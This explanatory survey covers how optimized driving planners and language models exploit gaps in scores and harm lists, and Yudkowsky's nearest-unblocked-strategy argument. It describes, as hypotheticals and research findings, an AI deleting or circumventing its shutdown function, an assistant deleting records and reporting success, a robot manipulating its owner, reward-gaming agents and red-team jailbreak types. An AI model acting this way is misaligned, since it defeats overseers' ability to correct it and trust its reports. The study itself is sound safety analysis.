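Developers train some recent planners directly on a score that depends on who was at fault in a collision. NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of driving among replayed traffic, gives a planner a score of zero if its vehicle is at fault in a collision with another road user. It ignores collisions that aren't the vehicle's fault, as *MomADv2* (2026) explains. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several planners before and after developers optimized them for such scores.

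The clearest problem Zhu and colleagues found is unrelated to fault: the original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on the scored properties, but one trajectory in each pair ran against traffic for an average of 8.8 meters. The paired scores differed by about 0.00002.

Optimization sometimes made this unlisted behavior worse. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the smaller version of a planner named ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, with its score rising from 0.738 to 0.846 and its compliance from 0.946 to 0.963. Zhu and colleagues say NoRD had more room to improve because its score started lower. The score also rewards progress, so neither change in compliance can be attributed to the collision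 rule.

Penalizing driving into oncoming traffic in the score seems to help. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes a multiplier in nuPlan's own score that reduces the total for this behavior, and the second version of NAVSIM has a similar rule. Zhu and colleagues also studied TOAD, which searches for high-scoring trajectories without retraining the planner. Under the old score, the candidates with the highest predicted scores became worse at keeping to the correct direction. When TOAD optimized the new score instead, the trajectories it chose kept to the correct direction slightly better on average.

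A test of the fault exemption would instead count, before and after optimization, the collisions excluded from the score. NAVSIM could reveal only some of the possible harm, because a replayed following car can hit the ego vehicle but can't swerve into a third car to avoid it. A planner trained there might learn that braking in front of others carries no penalty, although the score's time-to-collision term may discourage some of this.

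Jaeger and colleagues describe a planner that exploited a different rule, an earlier CARLA reward design that rewarded the car for driving at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Green phases in CARLA are short, so the car sometimes learned to wait through them and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights. Jaeger and colleagues instead reward the percentage of the route completed, which has a finite total and so removes the incentive to wait.

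In one example, a trained planner also avoids a crash that wouldn't have been its fault. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning with rewards for progress and safety, shows the ego vehicle making a left turn slightly wider to stay clear of another car. One scene isn't enough to tell how often the planner does this, or whether it would still do so if the detour reduced its progress more.

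## Fixed harm categories in cost models for language models

A driving simulator can detect a collision by comparing the positions of two cars, but no program that simple can check whether text is harmful. Researchers who constrain language models therefore have people judge text against a list of harms, then train a neural network to imitate those judgments and use its output as the cost. This list has gaps, as the lists for robots and cars do, but the effects of the gaps are harder to predict because the network scores every answer, including kinds that nobody considered.

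*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, which extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. *Safe RLHF* adds a second network, the cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. The simplest description treats the user's prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action, so an episode lasts one step.

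### From labels to a cost

The labeling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a companion project by largely the same group at Peking University. The group released about 334,000 safety labels for nearly 100,000 prompt-answer pairs.

1. Labelers check each pair against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it is risk-neutral in all 14, meaning roughly that it neither causes nor promotes harm of any listed kind. They judge prompt and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by a good refusal is safe.
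2. Labelers then rank several answers to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer ranks high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.
3. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

Researchers use a fixed list of harms partly to help people agree on safety judgments. In their first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had labelers judge safety and rank answers in one pass. The labelers and researchers disagreed about whether wrong answers were also harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. Agreement rose by about 15% once labelers checked for 14 specific harms.

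Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In each comparison, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. Training minimizes

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The second is small when harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it. For example, an answer with a safe label adds about 0.13 to the second term if its cost is −2 and about 2.13 if its cost is +2. Zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe.

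On test data, the first cost model gave 95.62% of answers a cost with the correct sign, and the models from the next two rounds did so for about 85%. All three ordered pairs of answers correctly about three-quarters of the time.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. They therefore used an ordinary CMDP, which limits the average cost, and set the threshold to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The multiplier works much as in the first section, except that the algorithm updates its logarithm, so the multiplier can shrink toward zero but never reach it.

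A limit on the average allows some harm, as with the robot that broke vases only in its tenth round. For example, a model that scores +6 on one answer in ten and −4 on the rest averages exactly −3.

### Three rounds of training in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They ran the procedure three times, with new labels and new reward and cost models each time, and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

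The first round used mainly existing collections of safety prompts. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves, a practice known as red-teaming, and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data had missed. They sorted the successful attacks into four types:

- The model refused but gave harmful information along the way.
- The prompt asked it to play a role or imagine a situation.
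- The prompt asked it to argue for something harmful.
- The prompt hid a harmful instruction inside a required format or among other commands.

These are mostly new ways of asking for familiar harms, and adding prompts is a different kind of patch from adding a category to the list. (Patching in rounds is also the pattern behind the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument.)

Labelers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 more helpful. None of the seven fixed penalties that Dai and colleagues tested, between 0.01 and 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

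These results are for small models that are now three years old, but the way Dai and colleagues measured harm still matters. Their test prompts came from a set they wrote for the 14 categories, from existing safety collections, and from a tenth of the red-team prompts. GPT-4 also judged harmlessness, and its instructions named the same 14 categories. So the 2.45% counts only listed harms, and an answer that did some other kind of damage would have been counted among the 97.55% that were harmless.

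### The fourteen categories and four other harms

The table condenses Ji and colleagues' definitions and the examples they gave labelers.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Hostility toward a group, vulgar language |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Unfair treatment, prejudice that the answer doesn't rebut |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Threats, teaching criminal methods |
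| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Fraud, tax evasion, hacking, some copyright issues |
| Privacy violation | Stalking, disclosing home addresses |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Illegal drugs, illegally made firearms |
| Non-violent unethical behavior | Lying, cheating, bullying, "any other form of unethical conduct" |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | Pornography, explicit messages |
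| Controversial topics, politics | Strong one-sided opinions |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | False claims about what is legal or safe |
| Terrorism, organized crime | Propaganda, trafficking |
| Self-harm | Suicide, self-injury, whether physical or emotional |
| Animal abuse | Cruelty, neglect |
| Child abuse | Physical, emotional or sexual abuse, exploitation |

Ji and colleagues concede that the categories may not cover every harm that can arise when a chatbot answers questions. Four possible omissions illustrate the limits of the categories.

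Flattery that confirms a false belief is on the list of harms if the belief is dangerous, but otherwise it is mostly left off. One example for labelers marks an answer unsafe for agreeing that it is fine to eat 4,000 mg of salt. If a chatbot instead calls a user's flawed proof of a famous conjecture brilliant, the misinformation category doesn't apply, because it covers falsehoods about ethics, law and safety. In another example, an answer gets the events of January 6th completely wrong and still counts as safe. A strict labeler might object to the praise for the proof because the category for non-violent unethical behavior includes lying. But the instructions for ranking answers include the line "we do not consider Honesty!", with exceptions for matters such as law, morality and personal safety.

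The reward could make this worse. Ji and colleagues told labelers to ignore correctness when ranking helpfulness and to prefer the more persuasive and influential of two similarly helpful answers. Flattery can therefore raise the reward without raising the cost.

**Encouraging emotional dependence.** A chatbot tells a lonely user that it understands him better than his friends do and that he should talk to it every evening. The self-harm category mentions emotional harm, but its examples are suicide, self-mutilation and thoughts of taking drugs. The phrase "any other form of unethical conduct" could cover the chatbot's reply if a labeler thought of it. A larger obstacle is that labelers judge one prompt and one answer, so they see a single reply that looks kind, while the harm builds up over weeks of conversations. Dai and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work.

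**Insecure code.** A user asks for a login page, and the chatbot writes one that lets an attacker read the password database. The financial crime category includes hacking as an example, but the chatbot hasn't helped anyone hack. The privacy category covers unauthorized access to personal data, but a stranger may gain that access only later. A labeler would also have to notice the flaw, and Dai and colleagues selected labelers for their English and their agreement with the researchers' answer key, not for programming skill. The labels work better for code with an openly harmful purpose. When a red-team prompt asked for a Python program to judge government officials by race, Beaver-v1 wrote it and Beaver-v3 refused.

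A cost model with fixed harm categories can miss harmful actions taken through tools. For example, an assistant with access to a company's files might delete customer records to free up disk space and report that the job is done. No category clearly covers accidental destruction. Some deliberate actions, such as emailing private records to a stranger, would match a category's definition, but the cost model scores text, and "the job is done" is harmless text. Adding a fifteenth category wouldn't help unless labelers and the cost model could also see what the assistant did. The costs for the household robot in SafeVLA didn't have this problem because they applied to events in the simulator.

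The definitions therefore leave out insecure code and accidental damage through tools almost entirely. Whether they cover flattery and dependence depends on the subject and the labeler, whereas in Safety Gym the program always gives the free vase a cost of zero.

### A cost that is rarely zero

When a harm left off the list appears in the training data, labelers mark it safe, and the second term of the loss pushes its learned cost below zero. This is worse than a cost of zero because the language model maximizes $R-\lambda C$, so a negative cost raises an answer's score. Suppose $\lambda=1$, the flattering reply about the proof has a cost of −3, and a blunt correction has a cost of −1 because it contains a few harsh words. The cost term then favors flattery by 2 points before the reward is counted. Negative costs also lower the average cost, which leaves more room under the constraint for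 harmful answers elsewhere.

The rankings can also have the opposite effect. Ji and colleagues told labelers that when two answers are similarly safe, the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance and a more balanced view is safer. A labeler following this advice would rank a measured response to the flawed proof as safer than the flattering one, and the cost model would learn to give flattery a higher cost, even though no category on the list names it.

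The harmlessness ranking is limited because Ji and colleagues required every answer labeled safe to rank ahead of every answer labeled unsafe. If labelers mark an answer that encourages dependence as safe, they must also rank it as safer than an answer labeled unsafe merely for foul language. The rankings are also noisy, since labelers agreed on the harmlessness order only about 61% of the time, compared with about 82% for the safety label.

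If the harm doesn't appear in the training data, its cost depends on how the network generalizes. The BeaverTails prompts came from red-team collections meant to be provocative, so an ordinary request for a login page would be unusual there. The network might give the insecure code a low cost because it resembles other polite, useful answers, or a higher one for some accidental reason, and no one chooses the cost in either case.

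Ji and colleagues also tried a cost based more directly on the list of harm categories. They trained 14 classifiers, one for each category, and used either the average or the highest of their probabilities as the cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, the language model trained with the usual cost model beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness 82.57% of the time, compared with 64.50% for the model trained with the highest probability and 59.07% for the one trained with the average. Ji and colleagues suggest that the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. The usual cost model is clearly the better training signal, but the comparison doesn't separate listed harms from unlisted ones.

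### Harmless answers with a high cost

A learned cost can also penalize harmless answers. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model does this systematically, partly because of its training loss.

In their example, two answers to a prompt both have safe labels, but labelers consistently judge one slightly more harmful. The safer answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has a cost of $C_2$. If the data contain $N$ comparisons and $K$ safety labels, the best value of $C_2$ satisfies

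$$\sigma(C_2)=\frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_2+0.9}}.$$

At $N=2K$, the solution is about 0.1, so the cost model classifies a safe answer as unsafe. Comparisons quickly outnumber labels, since five answers give ten pairs.

The example depends on holding the safer answer's cost at −0.9. Both terms of the loss get smaller as that cost falls, so a network that could lower it to −5 would satisfy the ranking and keep both answers below zero. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on extreme scores in the second and third rounds, which limits how far the cost can fall. The example also treats all ten comparisons as comparisons of the same two answers. It shows that the two terms can conflict, but not how often they do in practice.

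Pandit and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts to a model trained with Safe RLHF, scored its answers with both their own cost model and Safe RLHF's, and had human experts check the answers that either one classed as safe. Their own cost model classed 786 answers as safe, of which the experts confirmed 714. Safe RLHF's cost model classed only 94 as safe, of which the experts confirmed 86. Safe RLHF's cost model therefore rejected at least 88% of the answers that the experts considered safe.

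XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that contain alarming words. A high score means that the judge accepted useful answers to the innocent prompts and refusals of the harmful ones. The Safe RLHF model's answers scored 0.89 with human judges and 0.07 with Safe RLHF's cost model. The cost model even classed refusals as unsafe, including one that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning.

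These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified at least about 85% of their own test answers correctly, and a network that rejected nearly everything couldn't have done that on data with a substantial share of safe answers. The gap might come from the different prompts or from how Pandit and colleagues ran and scored the older model. They also have a rival method to promote. Even so, the older model seems likely to be somewhat sensitive to keywords.

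Because the cost model is sensitive to alarming words, the cost applies more widely than the list of harms. This would protect people from unlisted harms only when the harmful answer contained such words, which insecure code and flattery usually don't.

The same training also fails to prevent some harms that are on the list. Pandit and colleagues tested both models on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. Their cost model scored 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers as unsafe, compared with 14 of their own model's. In one example, the Safe RLHF model called money laundering highly illegal and then described how to do it, even though financial crime is one of the 14 harm categories on the list.

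Pandit and colleagues' cost model learns from safe and unsafe labels rather than rankings. They label an answer unsafe if it contains information that could help someone with malicious intent, whatever the user's purpose. This is a sensible rule for jailbreaks, but it focuses on misuse, and a user isn't misusing a chatbot that flatters them. They acknowledge that their 2,500 training examples can't cover all the unsafe prompts found in practice.

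### Leaving a category out of training

The most direct way to test whether a learned cost covers harms outside its list would be to remove every example of one harm from the training data, then measure how often the trained language model produces that harm. Several 2026 studies come close to this in different ways.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with one that can give more weight to the highest-cost answers. It tests its models on HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark that was not used to train the reward, cost or language models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all versions were substantially less harmful than the model before reinforcement learning, and several also compared well with Safe RLHF. This shows that the training carries over to new prompts, but those prompts may ask for familiar harms, since most of HarmBench's subjects, such as cybercrime,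 harassment and illegal activities, have a counterpart among the 14 categories.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts prompts into harm categories and finds that the rare ones, each with less than 5% of the training prompts, together make up 39% of the test prompts. The paper's Staged-Competence method cut harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% in these rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the well-covered ones. The relative drop is about three-quarters in both, which is good evidence that the method can reduce a harm without many examples of it. However, the final rate of harmful answers was still 1.7 times as high in the rare categories, and the result may not hold for categories with no training examples.

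*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models trained on one narrow harm and tested on others, such as models trained on harassment and tested on chemical and biological requests. The researchers excluded HarmBench's copyright prompts because even their reference models and larger, fully safety-trained models did badly on them. They think the most likely reason is that their training prompts had no decent copyright examples, though they also mention a possible problem in the written principles they trained on. If the first explanation is right, training on many other harms didn't teach those models to respect copyright.

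*aiXamine* (2026) measures how uneven the safety of finished models is, using tests with 215 categories in all. In its safety-alignment tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 16.8 points. Grok 3, for instance, scored above 90 in two of the five categories of one test and below 70 in the other three. The paper concludes that safe behavior depends on the category and generalizes poorly. This fits the copyright result, but outsiders don't know which harms the developers trained on, so a low score might reflect a category missing from training or a harder one.

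The results suggest that a little training on a harm helps a lot, and that omitting a harm from training may leave a real gap in safety. None of the results isolates the cost model's effect from that of the rest of the training, so they don't show whether the learned cost itself covers unlisted harms.

### Later lists

Many of the methods that followed Safe RLHF changed the optimization but kept the same harm labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy the constraint with high probability, rather than only on average in training, but it trains its cost model on Ji and colleagues' data. Any such guarantee applies only to the cost model's score, so it does not cover harms the score misses, such as an insecure login page.

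Some researchers also use the list to filter the data. *STAR-1* (2025), a small safety-training set for reasoning models, has eight categories. GPT-4o assigns each harmful prompt to one or more of them, and prompts that fit none go into an "Other" group, which the researchers discard because it contains harmless prompts and cases on which people disagree, such as politically controversial topics. This makes the data cleaner, but it would also discard the first examples of a harm that nobody had named yet.

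BeaverTails-V, a successor to BeaverTails that includes images, divides harm into nine main domains and 20 subcategories. *SGM* (2025) lists "Physical and Psychological Harm" and "Unethical Betrayal and Deceptive Behavior" among the main domains, and these seem better suited to emotional dependence and flattery than the original categories. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that the 14 BeaverTails categories include broad, subjective classes, such as non-violent unethical behavior, that can diverge from hazard lists in the style of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. A designer who preferred crisp definitions might narrow the list by dropping that category, which contains the only clause that could cover dependence.

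*Shieldstral* (2026), a model that checks text for harm, takes the target category as a written query along with the text. Its developers test it on 90 categories that they designed separately from the training categories. The two sets cover similar kinds of harm under different names and at different levels of detail, so the test measures whether the model understands a reworded list. It is less clear whether the model could recognize a truly new harm from a description.

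Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, make the list of harms easier to change. They attach small add-on networks to an unmodified language model. One add-on, the router, classifies each answer as one of six types of harm (profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behavior, violence and a general type called "harm") or none. If it picks a harm, another add-on trained for that harm rewrites the answer. To add a new harm, a designer trains one more add-on and retrains the router, without retraining the language model.

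Campbell and colleagues reused data from BeaverTails and Safe RLHF but replaced the original labels with ones assigned by another model, Granite Guardian, because the criteria differed. The router scored above 80% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, across the categories. This score therefore measures agreement with Granite Guardian, including any mistakes it makes. The system also handles only one harm per answer, although real answers may contain several.

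The table applies the four-harm test to three of these lists. The entries for BeaverTails-V go by the names of its main domains.

| Harm | BeaverTails, 14 categories | BeaverTails-V, 9 domains | Campbell and colleagues, 6 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that confirms a false belief | Only if the belief concerns safety, law or morality | Probably, as deception or false information | No clear fit |
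| Encouraging emotional dependence | Only through the catch-all clause | Probably, as psychological harm | Possibly, as unethical behavior |
| Insecure code | No | No clear fit | No clear fit |
| Harmful action through a tool | No, the labels cover text | No, the labels cover images and text | No, the router reads text |

Campbell and colleagues' design would make it fairly easy to add insecure code as a harm category. A designer would need pairs of insecure and corrected answers, a new add-on and a retrained router. An assistant that deletes files would be harder to handle, because rewriting its report doesn't restore the files.

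## The nearest unblocked strategy argument

A designer who finds a harm missing from the list can add it, as Campbell and colleagues' add-ons would allow for insecure code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that this repair fails in a predictable way. His argument appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains problems in AI alignment. Suppose an AI's decision criterion ranks an action $X$ first, and its programmers add a penalty $P$ that they think excludes every action of that kind. The AI's next choice may be $X'$, the option most like $X$ that doesn't trigger $P$.

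### Patching an AI that maximizes happiness

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy, with happiness defined as a certain brain state. He assumes that the programmers see the AI's plans before it acts, and that it neither deceives them nor resists changes to its goal. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then give it more computing power, and it finds new options as it learns about the world.

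| The AI's new plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 for any event in which the AI administers heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for cocaine, marijuana and the other prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | A penalty for forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
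| Pay humans to administer heroin | A penalty for anyone who gives people such drugs against their will, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | A penalty of 100 for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. It grows more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it thinks of altering human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and the programmers can't patch it.

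In round $i$, the AI has a goal $U_i$, and its best available plan is $X_i$. The programmers dislike that plan, so they subtract a penalty $P_i$, making the goal $U_{i+1}=U_i-P_i$. The AI's behavior then looks fine until it gains more options and its best plan becomes one similar to $X_i$ that narrowly avoids the penalty.

The example assumes that a penalty of 100 is large enough. An AI that expected heroin to add 150 units of happiness would administer it anyway, like the agent that crashes because it expects more reward elsewhere. The exception for psychiatric hospitals shows that a patch broad enough to block the evasions also blocks some legitimate medicine.

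### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The AI's ranking of everything outside the penalty survives the patch.
2. Close neighbors of $X$ exist that the penalty doesn't cover, and they score nearly as well.
3. These neighbors are bad for the same reason that $X$ was bad.
4. The designers can't list all of the neighbors.

If an AI picks whichever option scores highest, a penalty lowers the scores of the options that trigger it and leaves the others alone, so the AI picks the best of the others. An agent with a few scripted responses, such as a vacuum cleaner that turns at random whenever it bumps into something, has no second-best plan that serves the same goal. Yudkowsky thinks poor planners can still have the problem. If an early chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, a ban on that move might lead it to throw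 the queen onto the left edge. The ranking of the remaining options would change if the agent treated the penalty as evidence about what its designers want, which is the basis of Stuart Armstrong's reply below.

Whether a blocked strategy has close neighbors depends on the option space. Yudkowsky's counterexample is tic-tac-toe. If an agent is penalized for playing in the center, anyone can check that none of the other eight squares works almost like the center. The real world has far more options. For example, many chemicals do roughly what heroin does.

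The neighbors also have to score well. Suppose $X'$ differs from $X$ by an amount $\delta$, and the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of difference. Then

$$U(X)-K\delta\;\le\;U(X')\;\le\;U(X),$$

and the AI's replacement plan, being the best one left, must fall in the same narrow band. So the replacement is close to $X$ in score. It is close to $X$ in kind only if no very different plan falls in the band too. If heroin scores 100 and cocaine 98, a completely unrelated plan worth 99 would beat cocaine. The word "nearest" therefore claims a little more than the argument delivers, and a designer who searches only among close relatives of the blocked plan may look in the wrong place.

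The premise that neighboring strategies are bad for the same reason seems the easiest to challenge. In the happiness example, the AI chooses heroin because it forces the brain into a pleasant state, which is also roughly why people object to it. Any plan that scores as well by the same means therefore does the same harm. But often the harm is incidental to the score. A delivery robot might cross wet paint because the route is short, when a route just beside the paint is nearly as short and ruins nothing. Here the nearest unblocked strategy is what the designer wanted. Most hazard zones in robot benchmarks are like the paint, which is why penalizing robots for entering them can work well.

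Yudkowsky uses the example of poison to support the claim that designers can't list all the neighbors. The single word "poisonous" covers a very complicated region of the space of possible molecules. People can easily say "not poisonous" because they already have the concept, but an AI without it needs the region described some other way.

The claim fails when the option space is small and fixed. If $n$ harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, and each patch blocks at least one of them without blocking anything harmless, then at most $n$ patches are needed. In tic-tac-toe, $n$ can't exceed nine. In a richer setting, $n$ could be extremely large, and in Yudkowsky's story it also grows between rounds. He concedes that patching might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them edit its goal, although he wouldn't want to rely on that.

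Human behavior provides some evidence for the argument. Yudkowsky observes that after a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law. He admits that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. Still, the comparison shows that the pattern occurs in at least one kind of goal-directed agent, and that lawmakers face much the same difficulties in patching rules as designers of algorithms do.

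### What "patch-resistant" means

Yudkowsky calls this sort of problem "patch-resistant". Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines it as a difficulty that most simple solutions fail to resolve and only regenerate elsewhere. A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable, and the page describes two ways the resistance can arise.

Some behaviors return in new forms after being penalized because they help with almost any goal. For example, programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more while running. The programmers subtract a million points from its score for deleting or blocking the function, so the AI writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. They then subtract a million points for running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off.

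Other behaviors return in new forms because the simple goal the designers wrote down doesn't capture their more complicated real aim. For example, an AI whose goal is more smiling proposes pinning people's lips into smiles. The designers change the goal to the brain states that usually go with smiling, and the AI proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that raise the body's own opiates. They require that happiness come from real events, and it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

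Arbital also gives a case from the history of AI in which patching became unnecessary. Researchers who represented knowledge as logical rules had trouble with burglar alarms. An alarm suggests a burglar, and an earthquake can set off an alarm, but an alarm during an earthquake probably doesn't mean a burglar. The researchers kept adding special rules for such exceptions. Causal models later captured all three facts in one compact structure, without special rules.

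Yudkowsky says that if designers could give an AI every relevant dimension of human value, they could exclude all the bad neighboring strategies by telling it to do $X$ but avoid "low-value X". A goal system like this would have what he calls "full coverage". The nearest unblocked strategy argument therefore applies only as long as nobody knows how to build such a system. He is pessimistic about building one with patches or a set of labeled examples, because he thinks human values have many independent parts, so getting one right does little for the others. He thinks mathematics is different, because a program that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem unaided could probably work out Gödel's theorem too.

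He also recommends letting an AI choose only among kinds of plan that its designers have approved, instead of among all plans except the forbidden ones. Leaving a good plan off the approved list makes the AI less useful, whereas leaving a harmful plan off a forbidden list may make it dangerous. The designers would still need to define the approved categories carefully, since "giving people medicine" includes some very bad plans.

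In a comment on the Arbital page, someone addressed as Paul, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, agrees with the reasoning but doubts that anyone will build the kind of system it describes. He thinks maximizing a goal and ruling out bad solutions with an improvised penalty "looks totally doomed", so sensible designers will try something else. Yudkowsky suspects that advanced agents will end up maximizing something over a rich space of options whatever their designers intend. Paul was talking about advanced systems, but the standard benchmarks for today's smaller ones closely match the approach he describes.

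### Learning the point of the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, proposed a solution in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner goes on to add rules for blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases, and then one for black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat these rules as examples and infer from them that it shouldn't break vases.

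Some learning of this kind is unavoidable. Even the rule about white vases has to apply at all times and in every room and light, and no programmer writes out those conditions. Armstrong asks whether the same process could go much further. Ideally, the robot would infer from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people that it also shouldn't imprison small children.

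The argument depends on the premise that the ranking survives the patch. In Yudkowsky's story, each patch changes only the scores of the events it names. The premise would fail for a robot that learned from patches, because it would also lower the scores of events nobody had named. A Lagrangian method with a hand-written cost does not lower the scores of unnamed events in this way, because it adjusts only the multiplier.

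Armstrong worries that the robot might learn "Manipulate the human" instead. He doesn't explain how, but one possible mechanism is that every patch follows an occasion when the owner saw something and objected. Those occasions fit the lesson "don't break valuable things", but they also fit "don't let the owner see anything that leads to a new rule". A robot that learned the second lesson could hide the pieces or talk the owner out of caring about vases. More patches of the same kind wouldn't help the robot tell the two lessons apart, because they would fit both equally well.

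One commenter on the post argues that neural networks tend to find the simplest pattern that fits their data, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white ones. Another answers that this helps only when the intended lesson is the simpler one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest explanation, and it is the wrong lesson. A third objects that the example is artificial, because a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop doesn't conclude that he may break the other stock.

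The child does generalize, but he already has a good idea of what a shop is and why his grandfather is angry. The robot may not get that understanding from the patches alone. In a later comment, someone who appears to be Armstrong calls the post old and says he no longer really agrees with it, without specifying which part he rejects. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained agents extend penalties to harms that nobody penalized.

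### Eurisko and the tournament rules

Another reader of Armstrong's post offered a real case. Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on warships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat reports in *Nature of Heuristics III* (1983) that Eurisko's fleet won in 1981, the organizers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

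Eurisko varied a starting fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and turned whatever distinguished the winners into design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it still had 46 ships when the enemy had one.

Several of Eurisko's tricks satisfied the rules while defeating their purpose. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the 100 left after the first crew hit could still run the ship.

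In an earlier paper of the same series, Lenat describes another trick and the organizers' response. Players had to hold some ships in reserve as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships for this, so that fresh ships could replace damaged ones. The organizers made the swap slower for 1982. Lenat claims that their changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one for a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. If he is right, the outcome was worse than Yudkowsky predicts, since Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a patch leave some nearby strategies open.

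The 1982 fleet, however, doesn't fit the word "nearest". According to Lenat, the bulk of the 1981 fleet was slow and armored, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armor. The fleets were alike mainly in principle. Eurisko had learned from the 1981 game that a nearly extreme design usually wins, and this still applied after the rules changed. Each ship had about 50 parameters with some ten values for each, which gave roughly $10^{50}$ possible designs, so designs similar to the old fleet's had to compete with many that were very different.

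Lenat also did part of the adapting. He reviewed the program's work after about every 12 hours of running time, discarded design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

The evidence is best for the 1981 fleet. The blog post *Note to Self* (2025) reproduces a full listing of 96 ships, 75 of them of one type, which matches Lenat's totals. Some details differ. Lenat mentions one tiny unhittable ship, but the listing has seven of that type. Lenat also says fighters able to fly themselves into battle prompted a rule change, but the blog post describes all the small craft in the 1981 fleet as riding inside larger ships.

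Some evidence for the rule changes comes from outside Lenat's papers. Doug Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) proposed abolishing repairs during battle and giving every shot a small chance of hitting an otherwise unhittable ship. Lenat says in one account that the new rules made that ship illegal, and in another that the end of repairs made it useless. But Housman's document is only a draft, survives in Lenat's own computer files, and doesn't mention Eurisko. It also gives other reasons for change, such as games that ran for more than 400 turns without a result.

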